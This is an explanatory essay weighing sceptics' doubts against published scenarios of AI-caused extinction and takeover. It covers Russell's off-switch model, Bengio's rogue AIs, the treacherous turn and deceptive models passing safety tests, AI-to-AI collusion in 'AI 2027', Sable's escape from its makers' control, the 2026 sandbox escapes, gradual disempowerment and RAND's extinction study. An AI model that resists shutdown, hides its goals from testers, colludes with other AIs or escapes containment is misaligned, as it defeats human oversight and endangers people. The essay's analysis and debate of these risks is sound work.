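# Is there a plausible concrete pathway from advanced AI to human extinction?

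## The sceptics' question and their reasons for doubt

Computer scientists have disagreed publicly since 2023 about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain how AI would kill anyone. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Yann LeCun thought they were wrong. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI.

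In June 2023, Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-education company Coursera, asked how AI could cause human extinction. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his newsletter's readers, he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI posed "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He promised to talk to people who might explain it, asked readers to suggest names, and said he would report what he learned.

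Three years later the question reached a far larger public. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan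 for aligning superintelligence.

The warnings that week concerned different outcomes. Hubinger's number was for extinction, the death of every human being. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given Axios a figure of 25% in 2025, but for things going "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and wrote that in that case "most people could die", which falls short of extinction. He was describing an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world that humans cannot reverse, whether or not humans survive. Humans could also lose control without a takeover, through gradual disempowerment, as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, the state and culture. The wider term, existential catastrophe, covers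 extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, including lasting disempowerment. It would not cover a pandemic that killed half of humanity and left the rest to rebuild.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Money, computing power and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any purpose. A rogue AI is an autonomous system that acts against human interests and outside human control. People who fear one generally expect it to arise from misalignment and instrumental goals together, even if it did not hate humans.

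### Ng's search for a scenario

Ng reported back at Halloween 2023, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. He described two answers from the people he had consulted, whom he did not name: a bad actor might use AI to create a bioweapon, or an AI system might drive humans to extinction inadvertently, as humans have done to other species. Ng found such arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", and that he could no more disprove them than prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

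The comparison is fair insofar as a possibility is not likely merely because nobody can rule it out, and anyone who asserts a serious risk should give reasons for it. It describes the evidence less well, because nobody can examine the aliens, whereas researchers can measure what AI systems do, and companies are spending heavily to make those systems more capable. Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had also published fuller answers by then than the two Ng summarised, and Ng's letter does not discuss them.

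In a statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Ng also put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next hundred years at about one in 10 million (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). An estimate that low is a strong claim, and the difficulty of proving a negative cannot support it. Hubinger's estimate for a ten-year period is at least a million times higher.

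At about the same time, Ng ran a small experiment, described in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, let users supply functions, which are pieces of software the model could choose to call during a task. Ng supplied a mock function for starting a global thermonuclear war. He then told the model to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, adding that humans were the biggest cause. He tried many different wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function and chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that the chance of a misaligned AI accidentally wiping out humanity while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal "seems vanishingly small". He thought deliberate misuse, above all for a bioweapon, deserved more study.

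The test does count against one old version of the worry, in which a machine takes an instruction too literally and kills everyone to satisfy it. GPT-4 evidently understood what people want well enough to avoid that. But the harmful option was extremely conspicuous, and the model faced it in short exchanges, without the means or the time to pursue a plan of its own. A run of clean trials also cannot establish that a probability is tiny. If an event fails to occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, so even a thousand refusals would leave room for a rate of 0.3%. The result also concerns only GPT-4, and a more capable system might recognise such a set-up as a test and behave well for that reason, which would make its refusals much harder to interpret.

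Ng has not changed his view since. On 17 September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of existential risk were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation, as he thought it had done earlier in the boom. Constantin found that the wave of posts after Coxon's came from imitation rather than coordination. It is reasonable to suspect companies' motives. Hubinger's post came weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios noted that many people read the post as either a blunder or marketing. Suspicion is less reasonable in the case of Coxon, who gave up his job. The motives of the people giving these warnings have no bearing on whether a mechanism for extinction exists.

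A separate charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and its use in war. The linguist Emily Bender made this charge in 2023, and *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) renewed it in September 2026.

### LeCun on motive and control

LeCun accepts that machines may become more intelligent than humans, but denies that they would want power or that their makers would be unable to correct them. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 opinion piece in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued similarly in June 2023 that AI has no motive to kill because it is code and lacks the evolutionary history that made animals fight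 for survival.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where several well-known researchers commented. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a toy model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. The model is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical framework in which an agent chooses actions that change the state of the world with some probability and tries to collect as much reward as it can. A human in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

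Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot's expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − p if it leaves the human alone, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero. A robot cannot fetch coffee if it is dead, as Russell had put it elsewhere, so it has a reason to stay switched on even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

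Zador replied that killing people is risky, because the survivors retaliate. In the model, if humans still stop the robot with probability q after it presses the button, pressing helps the robot only when q is smaller than p. Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't face this risk, but would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. The two men were talking about different outcomes. Zador had a good argument that killing all humans is rarely a robot's best plan, which bears on extinction, but the force field he suggested would itself be a small takeover.

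LeCun did not dispute the algebra, but he thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where engineers could design superintelligent machines and yet give them moronic objectives without safeguards. Cars without brakes would also kill people, he wrote, but people fit brakes. He argued that designers would add terms to the objective to penalise harm to people, and a large enough penalty does reverse the result of the sum above. They would add more terms whenever unforeseen behaviour turned up, much as societies use education and law to correct people's behaviour. He thought machines would be easier to correct than humans because engineers can modify their objectives directly. If all that failed, he argued, a second AI designed solely to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

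Russell's best reply drew on LeCun's remark that Facebook, where LeCun worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that competent people had put that objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had fixed the bad side effects after they emerged. He expected mistakes with AI too, and recalled that early jetliners lost wings.

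They disagree about whether correction will always come in time. LeCun's method of building, watching and repairing has worked for aircraft because no single crash threatened everybody and because an aircraft does not resist repair. An agent that has a reason to avoid being switched off has the same reason to avoid having its objective rewritten. Bengio, who in effect moderated the thread, added that mistakes do more damage as the systems that make them grow more powerful, which leaves less time to react. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9% chance of solving misalignment and that Russell would not. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as turntrout, later complained that everyone should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is an agent's best strategy, or that training produces an agent that seeks it, and that they had all missed this. Russell's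 model proves that the problem can arise from an innocent goal, but it does not establish how often it will.

LeCun faced Bengio again on 22 June 2023, in a Canadian series of public debates. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the resolution that AI research and development "poses an existential threat"; Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it. The share of the audience that agreed with the resolution fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this swing as a win for the sceptics. The swing is weak evidence of persuasion because, according to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), the voting system failed at the end and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email. Von Wendt admits to a strong bias towards Bengio's side.

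The two sceptics reached the same verdict for different reasons. According to von Wendt's summary, LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future but expected people to keep it docile, while Mitchell thought AI would stay below human level for a long time. Progress in AI weakens Mitchell's reason for confidence but does not directly weaken LeCun's. Von Wendt first listed Bengio as putting the existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

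By 2026 the two camps had real incidents to argue over. Several AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped their sandboxes, the sealed test environments meant to contain them, and hacked outside computer systems. In July agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun, who has left Meta to run a new company, AMI Labs, said these incidents did not worry him either (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini, 2026). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and he called the incidents totally preventable.

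LeCun may well be right about the cause, and a break-in at a software company is far from an AI takeover. But his explanation fits poorly with his 2019 argument that nobody competent enough to build powerful AI would neglect the safeguards, because he now says that many leading laboratories do not understand basic security. An agent that harms third parties while following its instructions is also close to what Russell had in mind, since his coffee robot has no malice. LeCun also argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous or able to devise new strategies in the real world, but the agents of 2026 have made that premise false.

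LeCun also makes an argument that does not depend on the competence of laboratories. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). If progress is gradual, smaller failures should give warning before a fatal one. The July incident was arguably such a warning, though its value depends on how the companies respond.

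### Pinker on intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence itself, which Ng and LeCun mostly leave unchallenged. He expressed scepticism about AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he objected to the style of reasoning, a chain of abstract steps with "one dubious assumption after another". In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk seriously, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport and that he still considers most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

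Pinker's central argument is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to machines and ends in omniscience. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism, "good at solving some problems but not others", and that however well it reasons, it lacks the knowledge of the world that comes only from observation and experiment. On this view, knowing that an AI is a thousand times more intelligent than a human tells us very little about whether it could conquer anybody.

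In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that he needs no such theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why the improvement should stop just short of human level. In 2022 he and Pinker took part in a discussion of GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two trophies on a table. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander also defends the idea of general ability. Humans who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Across generations of AI models, he writes, those that translate best also write the best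 sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in the additional skills.

This answers half of Pinker's argument well. Abilities that rise together across so many tasks behave enough like a quantity for Alexander's purpose, and he needs only a system better than people at whatever a takeover requires, not an omniscient one. The evidence on *g* does not answer the other half, which is about experiment. Even a machine that reasons perfectly cannot deduce how a new pathogen spreads or whether a new factory will run. It has to run trials, which take time, materials and often human labour, and can fail where people will notice. Since an AI could run experiments or have people run them, this limits its speed and secrecy more than what it could eventually learn. Those limits matter a good deal in any scenario where a complicated plan has to work the first time and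 opponents must suspect nothing until it is too late.

Pinker returned to the subject at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published on 23 November. He opens with the last act of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, and notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026) summarises Pinker's view as being that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir, in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary written in Rand's voice. Robbins also points out how much the two men agree on: both consider AI dangerous, both want regulation, and neither wants a ban.

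Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". The criticism is fair in that nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. It applies to Ng's estimate of one in 10 million for the same reason.

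## The scenarios offered in reply

One detailed answer to Ng's question was already online when he asked it. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post from May 2023, sets out premise by premise how people might come to build an AI that turns on them. Other scenarios followed, some written as stories that give a date for the end of the world. They differ widely in how a capable AI comes to kill people, and only a few end in extinction.

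### Bengio's rogue AIs

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system whose behavior could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humans and perhaps endanger the species. The definition therefore includes disasters that many people would survive.

He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a machine can have human-level intelligence, because the brain is itself a biological machine. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans because, unlike a brain, it can copy itself onto other computers, pool what the copies learn, and read the whole internet. Hardly any scientist disputes the first hypothesis, but Pinker's objection to the idea of superintelligence applies to the second.

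Three claims follow. People could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and pursues goals. Such an AI could go rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such goals, so once people understood the principles of superintelligence, they could build an AI that might go rogue.

In the simplest scenario Bengio describes, a person who wants mass death asks a powerful AI how to cause it. He notes that a nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region, whereas almost anyone could give an AI a murderous goal in ordinary language. Users had found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a few months.

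An AI could also cause the harm while pursuing an instrumental goal. It might turn most of the planet into computing infrastructure to do an assigned job better. Or, if asked to fix climate change, it might design a virus that decimates the population because its instructions were unclear about harm. Ng tested GPT-4 on something very close to the climate example, and the model behaved sensibly. Bengio's wider point still holds, because it does not depend on the AI misunderstanding what people want. An army or a company that wants to win may give its AI more autonomy than is safe, and the AI may fully understand that people would object to its methods.

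A stranger possibility is wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward. The name comes from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to stimulate its own brain, and kept pressing until it died of hunger or thirst. An AI that learned to set its own reward signal might prioritise keeping the signal on over everything else, including any rule against harming people. Bengio also expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour more autonomous systems, which would be better at deceiving people and gaining power.

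This shows at most that somebody could build a rogue AI. Bengio concedes the point and replies that there are several ways somebody might do so. But the rogue AI would then have to defeat humanity. By the time a small group can build one, governments and large companies will presumably have AI systems that are at least as capable, and far more computing power to run them on. A system that could have overwhelmed humanity in 2023 might fail against people with that kind of help. The argument therefore needs a further premise, such as that alignment is so hard that nobody has AIs trustworthy enough to use in defence, that attack is easier than defence, or that careful developers will hold back while reckless ones go ahead.

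In a later post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio agrees that safe AIs could help to fight rogue ones, but he would not rely on them alone. He worries most that a single algorithmic improvement, run on existing computing resources, could produce a system far more capable than any other, leaving the defenders with nothing comparable.

In the same post he offers a sum with a separate place for the missing premise. Let A be the event that within ten years a midsize company can afford to build a superhuman AI. Given A, let B be that somebody on Earth deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and C that somebody gives one instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. Let D be that existing defences protect us even so. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

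P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle factor is probably close to 1 if such systems are widely available, because a single person is enough. Suppose it is 0.9 and P(A) is 0.5. If the defences have a 50% chance of working, the risk is 22.5%. If they are 99.9% reliable, it is 0.045%. Bengio's routes to a rogue AI all concern the middle factor, which is the least disputed of the three, so someone can accept every route and still think the danger is small. These figures are also for catastrophe, which in Bengio's usage includes severe damage to democracy and human rights, so the chance of extinction would be lower.

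### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published the month after Bengio's first post, sorts the dangers into four categories by cause. Malicious use is deliberate, as when terrorists use an AI to make a weapon or a government uses one to entrench its rule. In an AI race, competition pushes states and companies to deploy systems sooner, and with less supervision, than any of them would like. Organisational risks are accidents, leaks and thefts at the institutions that build AI. OpenAI researchers, for example, mistakenly flipped the sign of a reward, which trained their model overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text. The paper traces the last category, rogue AIs, partly to proxy gaming, in which a system maximises a measurable stand-in for what people want. An AI that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game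 learned to circle through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race.

Five short stories illustrate the categories.

| Source of risk | What happens | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Extremists use a leaked AI model to design a virus | Millions of people die |
| AI race | Armed forces automate retaliation | A war devastates both sides |
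| AI race | Companies hand the economy over to AIs | Humans cannot regain control, with unspecified catastrophic results |
| Organisational risks | A company overrules its chief risk officer | Terrorists steal nuclear and biological secrets |
| Rogue AIs | An AI behaves well until switching it off costs too much | It may harm or kill people who are in its way |

In the war story, military officials ask AI systems for advice, find it better than their own judgement, and give the systems more influence. A new weapon then shortens the warning time before an attack, so each side lets its systems retaliate without human approval. The commanders know that a malfunction could start a war. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to do so. Eventually, a system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes at once. The other side's systems retaliate, and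 the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

An obvious objection is that governments might never take the last human out of a decision of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. They use the case to warn against automation, but it also gives generals a strong reason to keep a human in the decision. Still, the pressure to automate in this scenario is real, because a country that waits for a human decision may lose the ability to respond.

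None of the five stories ends in extinction. The argument about the AI race, which concerns why anyone would knowingly risk extinction, comes closest. Suppose that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, with extinction as the result, and that refraining carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If extinction is E times as bad as defeat, going ahead looks better when 0.1 × E is less than 0.99, or when E is below 9.9. For humanity as a whole, extinction is surely more than ten times as bad as one country's defeat, but a leader who expects to die either way may weigh them differently. If two rivals both take the gamble and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%.

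This is a good account of how sensible people could end up in a disaster together, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. But the 10% is an assumption, and they do not describe how the lost weapons would kill everyone. Ng's complaint about vagueness is partly justified here. Even in 2025, Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reported "a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from current systems to a catastrophic threat.

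### Takeover by AI

Most takeover stories rely on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI with goals of its own does best by cooperating, because humans will correct or switch off a system that misbehaves. Once it is strong enough to stop them, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Bostrom called the change in behaviour a treacherous turn.

The last of the five stories in Hendrycks and colleagues is an example. A company tests a new model for bad behaviour and retrains it until it passes. The model has learned to do well on the tests, but it has also acquired a goal of self-preservation that the retraining fails to remove. After its release it is helpful, because unhelpful systems get shut down. People trust it, supervise it less and come to depend on it, until switching it off would be extremely disruptive. Then it secures some of its hardware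 and starts to pursue its own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose engine software lowered emissions only during laboratory tests.

If the idea is right, the doubt about Ng's clean trials applies to safety tests in general, because an honest model and a sufficiently clever deceptive one would both pass. Sceptics may reasonably dislike a hypothesis that no amount of good behaviour can refute, but researchers can still test it. They can look for situations that a model does not recognise as tests, or try to read its goals from its internal workings.

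It is doubtful that an AI could hide its goals as completely as a treacherous turn requires. The AI and its predecessors would all have to understand the reasons for hiding their goals before doing anything that revealed them. The sandbox escapes of 2026 were discovered, which suggests that at least some misbehaviour becomes visible early, although nobody can count the cases that remain hidden. A treacherous turn is also only a way of gaining power, and an AI that succeeded might not go on to kill anyone.

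Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a takeover would not require superintelligence. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies could do research, earn or steal money, and pay for more computers and more copies. If they shared an aim that conflicted with human interests, humans would face a hostile population as able as themselves and growing much faster. Karnofsky used "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody, so extinction is only one of the possible results.

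Hendrycks and colleagues imagine fewer copies that think faster. Ten thousand AI researchers working at 100 times human speed would each do 25 years of thinking every three months, although their experiments would not run any faster.

Numbers like these are frightening only if the copies act together. Copies of one model probably have similar goals, but if each only wants to finish its own task or collect its own reward, it has little to gain from a revolt. Their owners would also use some copies to monitor the rest. Much of the discussion has tried to establish that AI systems might soon seize vast power. Bales also points out, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, that this does not yet show that humans would lose theirs.

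In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Alexander and three others. It fills in many of these steps. A fictional American company automates its AI research, so that each model helps to build the next, and one model acquires goals its makers did not intend. Staff find evidence of this while a Chinese rival is only months behind, and in the "race" ending a committee decides to keep using the model. The model designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor makes itself indispensable to the American government and strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, under cover of a peace deal. Both countries rapidly build robots and factories. In 2030, when the AIs no longer need human workers, they kill almost everyone with biological weapons and hunt down the survivors.

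Pinker mocks the ending, in which humanity goes extinct, but the story's plausibility depends more on the earlier steps. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would destroy itself by killing them. For the story to work, automated research would have to squeeze years of progress into months, and robots would have to replace human labour throughout the economy a few years after that. The story also has an alternative ending, in which humanity survives because the committee, a handful of people, decides to slow down.

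Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story about a single AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company lets its new model, Sable, reason for many hours on a vast number of chips. Sable realises that further training would change what it wants, and finds a way to prevent this without anyone noticing. It gets copies of itself out of the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic that gives its victims cancer. People turn to AI for treatments and give it more computing power, while robots take over the work of the dead. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent, and the remaining humans die as a side effect of what it builds. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one of many possible illustrations.

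A long plot like this is open to Pinker's complaint about one dubious assumption after another. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on the same subject, Christiano listed factors that make the danger worse, such as the large number of AI systems, which means that less human work goes into each one and people understand it less well. He said that one could remove almost any of these factors and some risk would remain. This supports the general case that AI could take over, but not the Sable story, which needs most of its steps.

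The economist Robin Hanson has made a different objection since 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated it on their shared blog. He thinks it unlikely that any one AI will leap so far ahead of its rivals that it can take on the rest of the world. Innovation mostly comes in many small improvements, which spread as people buy, copy and steal them, and even very inventive firms and countries seldom outgrow everyone else put together. A rogue AI would therefore meet others of nearly equal ability, many of them working for people with a strong interest in stopping it.

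This is a strong objection to Sable and to Bengio's fear of a sudden jump. The record so far supports Hanson, since several companies have kept roughly level with one another. Automated research could change that. If it made progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would matter as much as a lead of two and a half years does today. Hanson's objection is also weaker against *AI 2027*, where the rival AIs make a deal with each other that harms humanity. A balance of power among AIs protects humans only if some of the powerful AIs side with humans.

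### Slow loss of control

The slower scenarios begin in a world with many AIs, none of them dominant. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wrote that catastrophe would probably not take the form of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and he described two other ways to fail.

In the first scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A police force can reduce reported crime without making anyone safer, and a company can raise its profits without making anything of value. As AI gets better at pursuing such measures, the numbers improve but the world moves further from what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to understand it or change its course.

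The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a sudden failure, the "bang". Training may produce systems that try to expand their own influence, because such systems often do well in training. They behave well while it is to their advantage. Then a war or some other shock disrupts the arrangements that kept them in check, many of them fail at once, and humans cannot regain control. This is a treacherous turn that no single system plans. Christiano's essay ends with humans losing control and does not explain how everyone would die.

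In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why people could not simply reverse course. If they had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done. The AIs could stop any attempt to replace them, and almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI with no wish to go back.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could gradually lose power even if each AI system did what its designers intended. In this scenario, companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and states that do not depend on their citizens' labour have little incentive to represent them. AI also gives those states more influence over culture and behaviour, which makes it harder for people to organise against these changes. Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Kulveit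 and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that it could plausibly lead to extinction because human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources.

That last inference is the important one, and it contains several steps:

1. Most people can no longer earn a living from their work.
2. They depend on property, or on payments from states that do not need them.
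3. Companies and governments run by AI compete with them for land, energy and water.
4. People lose that competition and cannot get what they need to survive.
5. This happens to everybody, everywhere.

The first three are fairly easy to believe if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. The fourth does not follow from a falling share of income. If AI multiplied world output by 100 while the human share fell to 5%, humans would still have five times as much as they have now. People would starve only if their share fell faster than output grew, or if they could not afford things whose supply barely grows, such as farmland that AI companies want for solar panels and data centres. Chin also describes a pathway for gradual loss of control that ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive.

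Property law and public opinion might prevent that, and some AIs might remain loyal to humans. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* tests this hope with an analogy. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but other humans care only about their own growth and security. The representatives may well lose influence, because they spend resources on monkeys that their rivals can spend on growth. Humans have treated other animals in much this way, and many species have died out. Many others survive, some because people decided to protect them.

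Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the earlier steps. He objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening and fight about it. He expects backlash, conflict and sudden reversals, some set off by the expectation of advanced AI alone. The public uproar of September 2026 fits this expectation well.

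This is the strongest reason to expect opposition to the slide, but the opposition might still fail. Strikes, votes and revolts work because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could remove those needs. Resistance would then be most effective early, when the losses are small and the benefits of AI are easy to see. Jedlička does not claim that conflict would make things safe. Two countries fighting over AI might automate their armies faster.

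The fifth step is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues write about the resources that humanity needs to flourish, but a few thousand people living poorly in a remote place would need almost none of them. A competition for resources could kill an immense number of people and still leave such a group alive, unless the AI economy made the whole planet uninhabitable or something deliberately sought them out.

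## Could AI kill every last human?

Those few thousand people in a remote place are the hardest to kill in any extinction scenario. In 2025 a team at RAND, an American policy research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill them too. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

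### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which people often describe as existential threats.

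RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches its most confident conclusion about nuclear war, finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction by this route. Nine countries hold just over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions could not hit everybody, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the world's farmland.

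Pathogens worried them more. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, a disease would have to kill more than 99.99995% of humanity.

Whether 800,000 survivors could keep humanity going would depend partly on where they were. Spread evenly over the world's land, they would have nearly 200 square kilometres each, and many would never find a partner or enough help to grow food. But a real pandemic would be more likely to miss whole communities, such as islands that turned away every boat, and those could carry on much as before. RAND's team expected communities to isolate themselves like this, so an AI would need another way to reach them. The team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

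A small group of survivors might also die out later. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 research review, notes that some cataclysms from the distant past might cause human extinction if they happened today, and a few scattered settlements would be much easier to wipe out than a population of billions.

The RAND team found that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the world's yearly output of plastic, but making it would still take an enormous industry, which the AI would have to hide from every government. The RAND report calls this route "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our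 hypothesis", although the team could not say what AI would contribute to it. RAND therefore did not rule out extinction by AI. Vermeer concludes that the idea is not absurd, but that such an extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident.

According to the team, an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
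- the ability to persuade humans to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

AI's dependence on human maintainers is a severe constraint today, because a pandemic that killed them would stop the AI before it could kill the survivors.

RAND's list describes an AI that attacks a world still under human control. Critics of the report object that an AI would more plausibly take control first. Conquerors usually win by making resistance hopeless rather than by killing a whole population, and afterwards they can do as they like with the people who are left. An AI that had taken control could pursue survivors by any method, for centuries if necessary. RAND's assumption that the AI must hide its purpose from people who could still stop it would then no longer hold. The number of people likely to survive any one disaster would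 also matter much less, because no single disaster would have to kill everyone.

The objection is sound, but the difficulty then lies at an earlier stage. The AI must first take over the world and be able to run it without human workers. It also needs a reason to search for people who can no longer threaten it.

### Bioweapons and the evidence on uplift

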